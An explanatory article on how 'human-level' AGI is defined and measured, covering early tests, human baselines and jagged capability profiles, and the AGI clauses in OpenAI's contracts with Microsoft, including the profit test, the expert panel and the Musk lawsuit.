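# Human-level artificial general intelligence as a goal: how it is defined and what developers measure instead

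## What "human-level" and "AGI" mean, and what they leave open

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, and is usually explained as "human-level AI". Several companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they are working towards it. Neither term comes with a test, and the AGI Society, which runs the field's own conference and journal, says in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

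Companies, researchers and forecasters have written their own definitions of AGI. They also use substitute milestones, which are narrower, checkable targets such as a score on a set of test problems or the automation of a job. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that whoever sets the definition also determines when someone can announce that AGI has arrived, and that such an announcement moves company valuations and can trigger or delay regulation.

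### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. He meant machines that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and do any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious. Gubrud focused on their ability to replace people because he was writing about the danger of a war economy without tired or reluctant workers.

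Shane Legg came up with the same term a few years later without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on ambitious approaches to AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel found that title too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too, he recalled in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He asked friends for alternatives, and Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates this to 2001, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Goertzel did not love the name, but he preferred it to "strong AI", which already had a meaning in philosophy and implied that every existing program was "weak", even a strong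 chess program like Deep Blue.

The 2007 book used AGI to mean systems with some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control" that could solve many kinds of problem and learn to solve ones their makers had not foreseen. This definition emphasized learning, whereas Gubrud had described a replacement for workers. Both ideas are still in use, and both are often called AGI.

At first only a small circle used the term. Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, now part of Google. By 2018, about a decade after the term appeared as a book title, OpenAI had written AGI into its charter as part of its mission, although there was still no test for it.

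### Two tests that replace a definition

An operational definition states a procedure whose result determines whether a term applies. For example, a swimming pool might let anyone who completes two lengths into the deep end, which defines "can swim" without requiring the lifeguard to say what swimming is. AI has had operational definitions since before the field had a name.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game, instead of defining thinking. A man and a woman, both out of sight, answer typed questions from an interrogator who tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator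 would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. This was a forecast, though the figure is sometimes treated as the test's pass mark.

Turing's imitation game can be used without defining thinking or deciding whether the machine feels anything. It also leaves out the body, since typed answers draw what Turing called "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities. But the game rewards answering as a person would, which is different from answering as well as a person could. Turing recognized that a machine might think well in its own way and still lose, just as a man pretending to be a machine would be given away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He replied that this objection doesn't matter if a machine wins. A loss is therefore hard to interpret, though a win is still informative. A machine that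 plays well also hides its strengths. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the answer to 34957 plus 70764 comes after thirty seconds and is a hundred too low.

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) makes a related distinction between human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, and human-level intelligence, which achieves comparable results by any means. Definitions of AGI mostly concern results.

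In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed the "employment test", which AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces the proposal. Nilsson expected that some colleagues would find the test far too difficult, and he answered them, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" His sample of jobs, taken from an official list of job classifications, included financial examiner, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Progress towards passing is measured by the fraction of jobs that machines perform acceptably.

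Nilsson does not have to define intelligence or list its parts, because the labour market already divides what people can do into jobs. But someone has to judge whether a machine does a job "acceptably", and the "fraction" depends on how jobs are counted. If one of ten jobs employs half of all workers, a machine that can do the other nine scores 90 per cent by job title and 50 per cent by headcount.

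Other proposals of this type use a single task as the test. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) lists Nilsson's employment test alongside the coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and Goertzel's robot college student test, in which a robot must enrol at a university and earn a degree. MIRI ranked the degree as probably harder than the coffee and employment as harder still, the same order in which a person would rank them.

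The table lists what any definition of AGI has to settle and how far the two classic tests settle it.

| What a definition must settle | Turing's imitation game | Nilsson's employment test |
|---|---|---|
| Which people set the standard | The man whose place the machine takes | People who ordinarily do each job |
| Which tasks count | Anything typed questions can reach | Jobs on an official list |
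| Whether physical work counts | No, by design | Yes |
| Average or worst ability | One overall verdict, which a single giveaway can decide | A fraction, so failures lower the score without voiding it |
| How much autonomy | The machine answers alone | Open |
| Speed and cost | Five minutes in Turing's forecast; cost open | Open |
| Bare AI model or model plus tools | A digital computer with any suitable program | "AI programs", though roofing also needs a body |
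| Who judges | The interrogator | Open |

### Which people

"Human-level" has no definite meaning until a definition specifies which humans it refers to, and company definitions rarely do. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares the wordings used by Microsoft, OpenAI and Google and finds that each could mean the best human at a task, a randomly chosen human, or an average over humanity. Researchers who do specify the group differ widely. Among the definitions collected in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), one requires a system to perform most professions at the level of a typical human, while another requires it to match or beat the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task.

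Whether a system counts as human-level can depend on which people it is compared with. Suppose a system scores 55 out of 100 on a bookkeeping test. Adults in general average 50, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20, while working bookkeepers average 71, with a standard deviation of 12.5. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the system beats 60 per cent of adults but only 10 per cent of bookkeepers. Someone who compares it with the typical adult will call it human-level, while someone who compares it with the people an employer would hire will call it poor.

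Mixed samples can be misleading too. If a share *p* of the volunteers are bookkeepers, the system beats 0.6(1 − *p*) + 0.1*p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p* of the sample, which is less than half once *p* passes 0.2. A team that happened to find a quarter of its volunteers through an accountancy firm would report that the system falls short of the median person, while a team that recruited from the general public would report that it beats the median person.

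A claim about human level therefore needs a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks that the AI faces. Burnell and colleagues want those people to work under the same conditions as the system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. They propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, reasoning that real-world work draws on abilities that schooling develops. This choice is defensible, and it sets a higher bar than a sample of all adults would. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), another DeepMind group, accept either the general adult population or a sample of experts, and prefer experts where safety or economic effects are at stake.

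*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects more strongly. It argues that people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, and it calls the phrase "a sociological comparison". It also argues that even with a fixed baseline, humans are not general in any formal sense, since they fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for machines. The first objection is right about "human-level" used on its own, but saying which sample of people is meant answers it for practical purposes. The second matters only if AGI is supposed to mean universal problem-solving, and Goertzel had already conceded that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general.

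### Which tasks, and whether a test stands for them

Definitions also differ on which tasks count. Among those that *Pathways to AGI* compares, Microsoft's covers all tasks, Google's most cognitive tasks and OpenAI's most economically valuable work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that neither of the last two describes anything general, because economically valuable work is only a subset of tasks and "cognitive" seems to exclude physical ones such as walking. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, deliberately limits AGI to mental abilities and uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A system could therefore meet that definition of AGI and still fail Nilsson's test, which includes physical jobs such as dishwashing.

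*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) separates definitions that require a system to be able to perform any intellectual task a human can from those that require it to be able to learn any such task, given reasonable experience. This distinction goes back to Gubrud and the 2007 book. For bookkeeping, a newly qualified doctor who has never kept accounts would fail the first requirement but probably meet the second.

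No one can examine a system on every task, so a test has to stand in for the tasks it leaves out. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A test can lack validity if the system saw the questions during training, because it may be reproducing memorized answers. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a system that can search the internet during a test of historical memory, so that its score reflects searching rather than memory.

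Exams written for people can mislead when they are used to test machines. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that the designers of such exams assume test takers share the basic features of human intelligence. A written driving exam works tolerably for people because almost everyone who takes it can already see, judge distance and recognise a child. A machine that gets full marks may be able to do none of this. A human-level score is therefore weaker evidence about a machine than about a person, and how much weaker depends on whether anyone has checked that the score correlates with real performance.

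### Average or worst ability

How difficult people find a task is a poor guide to whether AI will fail at it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues showed this in a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. AI help substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) takes this experiment as a starting point. The literature often uses "jagged" to describe the uneven profile of a system that is very strong in some abilities and very weak in others.

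Morris and colleagues offer a way to measure it. For each task, they subtract the human average from the system's score and divide by the human standard deviation, then cap the result so that one extreme strength cannot outweigh the rest. They illustrate this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AIME 2025, a fifteen-question mathematics contest, the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the model scored 13.2, or 1.99 standard deviations above average. On a set of visual puzzles, the human average was 64.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model scored 41 per cent, or 1.02 standard deviations below average. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 standard deviations above the human average on the contest and 0.47 above on the puzzles, so it was both stronger and less uneven. These two tasks can only illustrate the method, and their human baselines are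 not equivalent. The mathematics baseline comes from experts and the puzzle baseline does not, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over ordinary adults in mathematics would be larger than 1.99 standard deviations.

Newer measurements show the same pattern. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated that, across eight clusters of ability, the systems it covered were strongest in factual memory, language and social cognition. Planning actions and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, were estimated to be among their weakest abilities. The systems differed much more in overall ability than in how their individual abilities ranked. The similar rankings may reflect something the systems have in common, or something in the test battery.

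When a system's abilities are uneven, whether it counts as human-level depends on whether one averages them or looks at the weakest. Suppose a system beats 90 per cent of adults at nine abilities and 20 per cent at a tenth. On average it beats 83 per cent, which is comfortably human-level, but its weakest ability falls well short, and it will do poorly in jobs that depend on that ability.

Judging a system by its weakest ability seems the safer rule, but requiring it to reach the human median in every ability sets a standard that most people fail, because their abilities are uneven too. If ten abilities varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Abilities tend to go together, but even if they were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. Morris and colleagues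 account for this by counting a system as jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses depart from the typical human pattern.

### Generality, skill and superintelligence

Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, and skill is how well it handles each. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else, while an ordinary adult is mediocre at chess but can also cook, console a friend and fill in a tax form. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, from 2023, put generality and skill on separate scales, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes as "breadth" and "depth". The generality scale has only two categories, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five grades of generality for AI agents, the highest of which covers the entire suite of human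 cognitive tasks.

Superintelligence, a level above AGI, means AI well beyond the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some writers treat the two as the same. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a text on the Marine Corps University's website, introduces "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence", and a reader who starts there will take any claim of AGI to mean that machines have far surpassed people. A February 2026 comment in *Nature* set a lower bar. As summarized by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, it held that general intelligence requires neither perfection nor mastery of everything, since no human has either.

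*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a work of economic theory, defines "minimal AGI" and superintelligence using a graph on which each person is a point, with competence on one axis and ability to coordinate on the other. A rubber band stretched around all the points would enclose every average that a firm of humans could reach. An AI inside this area is "minimal AGI", and one that beats the whole area is superintelligent. The definitions are clear, but some systems fit neither. For example, a system more competent than any human but worse at coordinating than most is outside the area without beating everything in it. Systems with uneven abilities are likely to fall into this gap, and may go from "not yet AGI" to "superhuman in most respects" without ever resembling a person.

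### Under what conditions, and who decides

Some definitions require a system to work without human help. A system that drafts a sound contract alone has shown more than one that needs a lawyer to correct each clause. The expert survey that Aguilera Briones cites, for example, counts only machines that do every task unaided, and do it better and more cheaply than workers. Many definitions don't mention cost or speed. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* criticizes definitions based on breadth of tasks because they "count outputs without counting costs". A system could meet such a definition even if it needed a fortune in computing to do what a clerk does in an afternoon. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately, partly because it depends on hardware and networks as well as on thinking. They note that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is worth much more than one that takes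 six hours.

What counts as "the system" also matters. A modern AI product consists of a trained model and a harness, the software around it that controls what it can remember, see and do. Burnell and colleagues would judge the whole, since companies often do not disclose the parts and users meet only the combination. They acknowledge the awkward result that the same model seems more intelligent with a better harness, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent. Morris and colleagues make the opposite simplification and compare the model alone with unaided people. Both papers came from Google DeepMind within two months of each other and share several authors.

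Someone also has to apply the definition, and may later want to change it. Aguilera Briones proposes that every definition of AGI include a record of who wrote it, who gains from a given verdict, who certifies the result and who may revise it. He compares a developer's own threshold to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which may be technically sound but is not independent. There can be legitimate reasons to revise a definition. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) notes that DeepMind's levels framework expressly leaves room to change its definition if the inner workings of AI systems become measurable. But a threshold that its owner can change is a weak basis for a contract or a law.

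Aguilera Briones tested one claim against six approaches to defining AGI to show how much the verdict depends on the definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held under the approach based on task performance, but failed under those based on graded levels of capability, human intelligence tests and the efficiency of learning new skills. Under the economic approach, it could not be settled without evidence that machines were replacing labour. The sixth approach, based on doubt that the term is useful, gave no yes-or-no answer. He chose and scored the definitions by himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so some of the results may be out of date.

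## OpenAI's charter definition and the AGI clause in its Microsoft contract

OpenAI, founded in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, published a charter of its principles in April 2018. The charter gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft used a version of this definition to set when Microsoft's rights to new OpenAI technology would end.

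One of the commitments in the charter itself depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if the rival comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years, and estimating that chance requires some idea of what would count as success.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

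The words "highly autonomous" rule out a tool that needs a person at every step, but the charter does not specify how much help a system may need. An accountant who asks her manager two questions a week is autonomous by any normal standard, but it is unclear whether a machine that asks two, or twenty, would qualify. *The OpenAI Mission*, written by the founders Brockman and Sutskever when the company set up its for-profit arm in March 2019, used "automated systems" instead. A payroll program that a clerk has to start each month is automated, so this wording includes machines that the charter's would probably exclude.

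"Outperform humans" is a higher bar than "human-level", because a system that only equals people would not meet it. Like other company definitions, it doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform, or whether speed and price matter. For example, it doesn't settle whether a translation program outperforms a professional if its translations are slightly worse but cost a thousandth as much.

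The hardest phrase to interpret is "most economically valuable work". Nearly everyone takes it to mean the majority of all work that has economic value, though it could also mean the work with the highest economic value. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a 2026 commentary, applies "most" to people instead and asks what outperforming "most people" would mean. This misreading is understandable because the charter doesn't specify which people a system must outperform. The commentary also asks whether anyone could measure such performance before companies deploy a system, or where law or ethics slows its use. For example, if only licensed doctors may sign prescriptions, a machine could be better at prescribing for years without doing any of that work.

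Even on the usual reading, a majority has to be a majority of something. The table shows an invented economy with 100 distinct tasks.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Hours a year | Pay per hour | Wages a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical work and writing | 60 | 12 million | $20 | $240 million |
| Care, building and repair | 25 | 23 million | $20 | $460 million |
| Management and negotiation | 15 | 5 million | $60 | $300 million |
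| Total | 100 | 40 million | | $1,000 million |

Suppose a system outperforms people at all the clerical and writing tasks and at nothing else. Those make up 60 of the 100 tasks, but only 30 per cent of the hours and 24 per cent of the wages. The system counts as AGI if the measure is tasks, but is less than halfway there if the measure is pay. If it then masters management and negotiation, it covers 75 tasks and 54 per cent of wages, but still only 42.5 per cent of hours, because so many people spend their days on care, building and repair.

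Wages also shift as machines improve. If competition from the system halves the pay for everything it does well, wages for that work fall from $540 million to $270 million, and total wages in the economy fall to $730 million. That work now accounts for 37 per cent of wages, so the system no longer outperforms people at "most" work by value, even though it has got no worse. A definition based on pay therefore needs a fixed base year, which the charter does not specify.

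OpenAI has also described AGI in other ways. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a description that does not mention work. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) used an even looser description, "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans", and a few pages later combined the "smarter" wording with the charter's. These differences hardly matter in a mission statement, but they matter a good deal when money depends on how AGI is defined.

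### The 2019 contract

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In its announcement of the deal, OpenAI (2019) said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. It also described an AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person.

The contract's different definition became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which is discussed below. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a news item from the trial, reports that the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter uses the same wording but refers to "systems" in the plural. On a strict reading, a hundred specialized programs that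 together outperform people at most such work could satisfy the charter, while the contract requires a single system that does so. A system with the scholarship that OpenAI described in its announcement might satisfy neither definition if most paid work turned out not to be scholarship.

OpenAI's non-profit board had the power to declare AGI, and Microsoft had no part in the decision. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide 'when we've attained AGI'* quotes the company's explanation that an AGI system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". If the board declared AGI, OpenAI would keep the new system for its mission, and Microsoft would lose access when the technology was most valuable. Under OpenAI's wording, Microsoft would keep its rights to earlier models.

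Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati of The Information report that Microsoft executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019, because people in the industry thought of AGI as a fantasy. Its vague trigger mattered little if neither side expected anyone to use it. By the time Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, according to Reuters, the companies had reason to argue over it.

### The $100 billion test

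In 2023 the two companies signed a further, undisclosed agreement that added a second test, known as "sufficient AGI", based on profit. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report on the agreement by The Information, which drew on documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

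The $100 billion figure comes from OpenAI's corporate structure. Its for-profit arm capped investors' returns, and any profit above the caps belonged to the non-profit. The earliest investors could receive a total of $100 billion, so the agreement set the threshold for AGI at the point where OpenAI could pay them in full.

This shifted the advantage to Microsoft, as OpenAI gave up most of its freedom to end Microsoft's access early. The board still decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but Microsoft could now hold it to a number that OpenAI was far from reaching. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029. Accounts of the terms conflict, so it is unclear how much risk Microsoft still faced. The Decoder cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed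 by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. Holmes and his colleagues later wrote in The Information that only a board decision could cut off Microsoft's access before 2030.

By this time OpenAI was using the charter to define AGI for the public, the profit test for investors, and a five-level scale of capability for its staff, set out in a paper that the company never published.

A profit test is attractive as a contract term because accountants measure profit every year by rules that both sides accept, and a judge can check the result without deciding what intelligence is. Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster strikes. Vague terms in these bonds led to bitter disputes, including a five-year legal fight after a 2008 hurricane, and the industry moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named place. Similarly,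 companies that buy experimental drugs often make later payments depend on US regulatory approval by a certain date.

The 2023 wording was less clear-cut than those examples, though, because it required the *ability* to generate the profits, which has to be forecast. If OpenAI had earned $15 billion in total and projected the other $85 billion over the next eight years, its bankers and Microsoft's could disagree about whether OpenAI already had that ability.

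Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence, because it depends on prices, competition, costs and time as well as on what a system can do. A program that only places advertisements could reach the threshold by earning $10 billion a year for ten years. A far more general system might never reach it, because a price war wiped out the margin or its owner gave it away. Two companies with identical systems could get opposite results if one paid twice as much for chips. And since the test added up profits over the years, a profitable company would get closer to the threshold each year even if its technology did not improve.

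In the contract, these errors could only delay a finding that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The Decoder describes the profit test as an addition to the wording about outperforming humans, so a lucrative advertising program would still not have counted as AGI. A system that outperformed people at most work would have counted only once it could also repay the investors. The test was a reasonable measure of whether Microsoft could expect its money, which was probably what Microsoft wanted to know.

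### The expert panel, and the end of the clause

On 28 October 2025 the companies replaced these terms in a wider deal that also allowed OpenAI to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still be the one to declare AGI, but that an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft no longer had to choose between accepting the board's decision and disputing it. OpenAI still controlled when the process began, because the panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration.

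A declaration of AGI would also now affect Microsoft less, because its rights to OpenAI's models and products ran to 2032 and included models built after AGI. If the panel agreed with OpenAI that AGI had been reached, Microsoft would still lose its exclusivity, both in the licence and in selling access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. It would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though these would lapse in 2030 anyway. OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, which Reuters puts at about 20 per cent of the total. If OpenAI took in $30 billion in a year, it would keep about $6 billion that it would otherwise have given to Microsoft. The new terms also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners.

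A panel would still need criteria for deciding whether AGI has been reached. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies had named no members, criteria or working definition. It added that their chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, had no shared definition or timeline even when they appeared together on a podcast. Without agreed criteria, the choice of members could determine the result. Aguilera Briones compared six approaches to AGI and found that they gave conflicting verdicts on the same claim, and a panel could include sincere supporters of each.

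On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new investment from Amazon and others, a joint statement from OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, "remains the same". The statement did not include the definition. The October terms on AGI therefore still applied. According to Reuters, Altman had said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI", but this was not a declaration to the panel, and the revenue payments continued. Reuters also cites a report by The Information that part of Amazon's investment might depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. Altman told CNBC that because AGI was near, OpenAI had stopped making deals that would end when it arrived.

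Two months later the Microsoft deal stopped depending on AGI too. OpenAI (2026) announced the new terms on 27 April in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

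OpenAI did not use the term AGI in this announcement. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report on the deal, also read it as a reference to the clause. That is the natural reading, and Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, has since said that the term no longer triggers a contract. It no longer matters for these payments who may declare AGI or who may object. OpenAI lost the chance to end them early, but their total is now capped. In exchange for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft got income that no board or panel could cut off. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have struggled to value a company whose payments to Microsoft, about a fifth of its revenue, might end because of an unnamed panel's decision.

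### AGI in Musk v. Altman

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, asked a court to decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, a decision the contract left to the board. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), filed in San Francisco on 29 February 2024, alleged that OpenAI's GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence, and asked the court to rule so. It also sought a ruling on Q*, a system that OpenAI was reportedly developing.

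Musk's evidence consisted largely of exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on a test of verbal reasoning for graduate school applicants, and had got 77 per cent on an advanced exam for sommeliers. Musk also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably pass for an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Because they called it incomplete, the quotation counts against his case as much as for it. The exam scores are also weak evidence under the charter's definition, because they do not measure what share of paid work the model could do. They fit better with the complaint's description of a machine with intelligence "for a wide variety of tasks like a human". In its 2025 filing, OpenAI described GPT-4 as "on the path to AGI", which implies that it had not reached AGI.

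Musk had a stronger point about the board, which decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of its members were replaced. Musk argued that most members of the old board had no financial stake in the company, whereas the new board lacked technical expertise and owed its position to Altman and Microsoft. He said it would therefore have "every reason to delay" a finding of AGI, so that Microsoft kept its licence. At the trial, a lawyer on Musk's side said Nadella had confirmed that he personally vetted the new members, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*.

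The contract also gave OpenAI a motive to declare AGI too early, because a finding of AGI would free it from its obligations to Microsoft and, under the 2025 terms, end the revenue payments. Its board might delay a declaration to please Microsoft or rush one to please OpenAI's own shareholders. This conflict of interest is a good argument for the outside panel that the companies later agreed on.

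The court never decided the question. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) recounts that Musk refiled the case in federal court a few months after the first complaint. By the time of the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, the case centred on whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust by moving away from its non-profit mission. Rocket Drew of The Information wrote that AGI was "ever-present" at the trial but was not discussed directly. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case", and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

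On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk vowed to appeal (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case put the 2019 definition on the public record, but the court did not rule on whether GPT-4 or any other system met it.

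### An undefined term in a defence law

Congress has used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a statute without defining it. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual US defence authorization act that became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee of senior officials. The committee's tasks include writing a policy for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and assessing whether adversaries are pursuing it. The section defines only "artificial intelligence", using a definition from an earlier act, and "innovation ecosystem".

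The omission does less harm here than it would in a contract. No payment or licence depends on the committee's view, and officials can plan for very capable systems without agreeing on where AGI begins. But they will find it harder to judge whether another country has achieved AGI, since two analysts using different definitions could draw opposite conclusions from the same intelligence reports.

The committee may also do very little. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that it has no dedicated staff or budget, and that as of 30 June 2026 no public material showed whether the department had set it up by the 1 April deadline. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. The department has to publish the unclassified part, so any working definition of AGI the committee adopts may appear there.

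## OpenAI's internal five-level scale and the paper it did not publish

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft treated AGI as something the company either had or had not achieved. At an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024, however, its executives presented a five-level scale of progress in which no level was called AGI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward `Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024) reported the scale two days later, with details from a company spokesperson. The table combines the fuller text of Bloomberg's report, which the South African news site TechCentral reprinted, with the short labels in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024).

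| Level | Name | What the AI can do | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Converse in ordinary language | None |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems | A person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Act on a user's behalf for several days | None |
| 4 | Innovators | Come up with innovations | None |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an organization | A whole organization |

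Executives told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. At the same meeting they demonstrated a research project using GPT-4 that they thought showed human-like reasoning. Senior leaders had drawn up the levels and called them a work in progress. They planned to show the scale to investors and others outside the company, and said they might adjust it after hearing from employees, investors and the board.

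The scale is hard to apply because each level measures something different. Level 2 is about difficulty, Level 3 about how long a system can work, Level 4 about originality and Level 5 about the size of the job. AI may not acquire these abilities in that order. A system that designs a new battery material but loses track of its task after two hours would have reached Level 4 without reaching Level 3. OpenAI gave no rule for whether to rate such a system by its highest level or by the last level before the one it missed.

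The short descriptions are also loose. TechCentral describes a system that can "come up with new innovations", while *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes one that can "aid in invention". The second description requires less, since even a pocket calculator can aid invention.

Goldman's main complaint was that the scale left out AGI, which OpenAI was founded to build. She asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at Level 4, Level 5 or some future Level 6, and suspected that the vagueness was deliberate. She thought it was convenient for OpenAI to be on the verge of Level 2, since this showed that the company was neither lagging behind nor alarmingly far ahead.

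### The September 2024 draft

OpenAI staff also described the scale in a paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which the company never released. In June 2025, WIRED reported on a version dated September 2024. In that version, a Level 1 system uses language fluently and does a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner. A Level 2 system does more advanced tasks at a user's request, including some that might take a trained expert an hour. "Five Levels" placed many of OpenAI's models at Level 1 and some close to Level 2, much as executives had told the staff in July 2024.

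The number of levels and OpenAI's place on them stayed the same, but the criteria changed. In the July version, Level 1 required only conversation. The September version also required usefulness, so a program that chats pleasantly but cannot summarize a lease or repair a spreadsheet formula would pass the July version but probably fail the September one.

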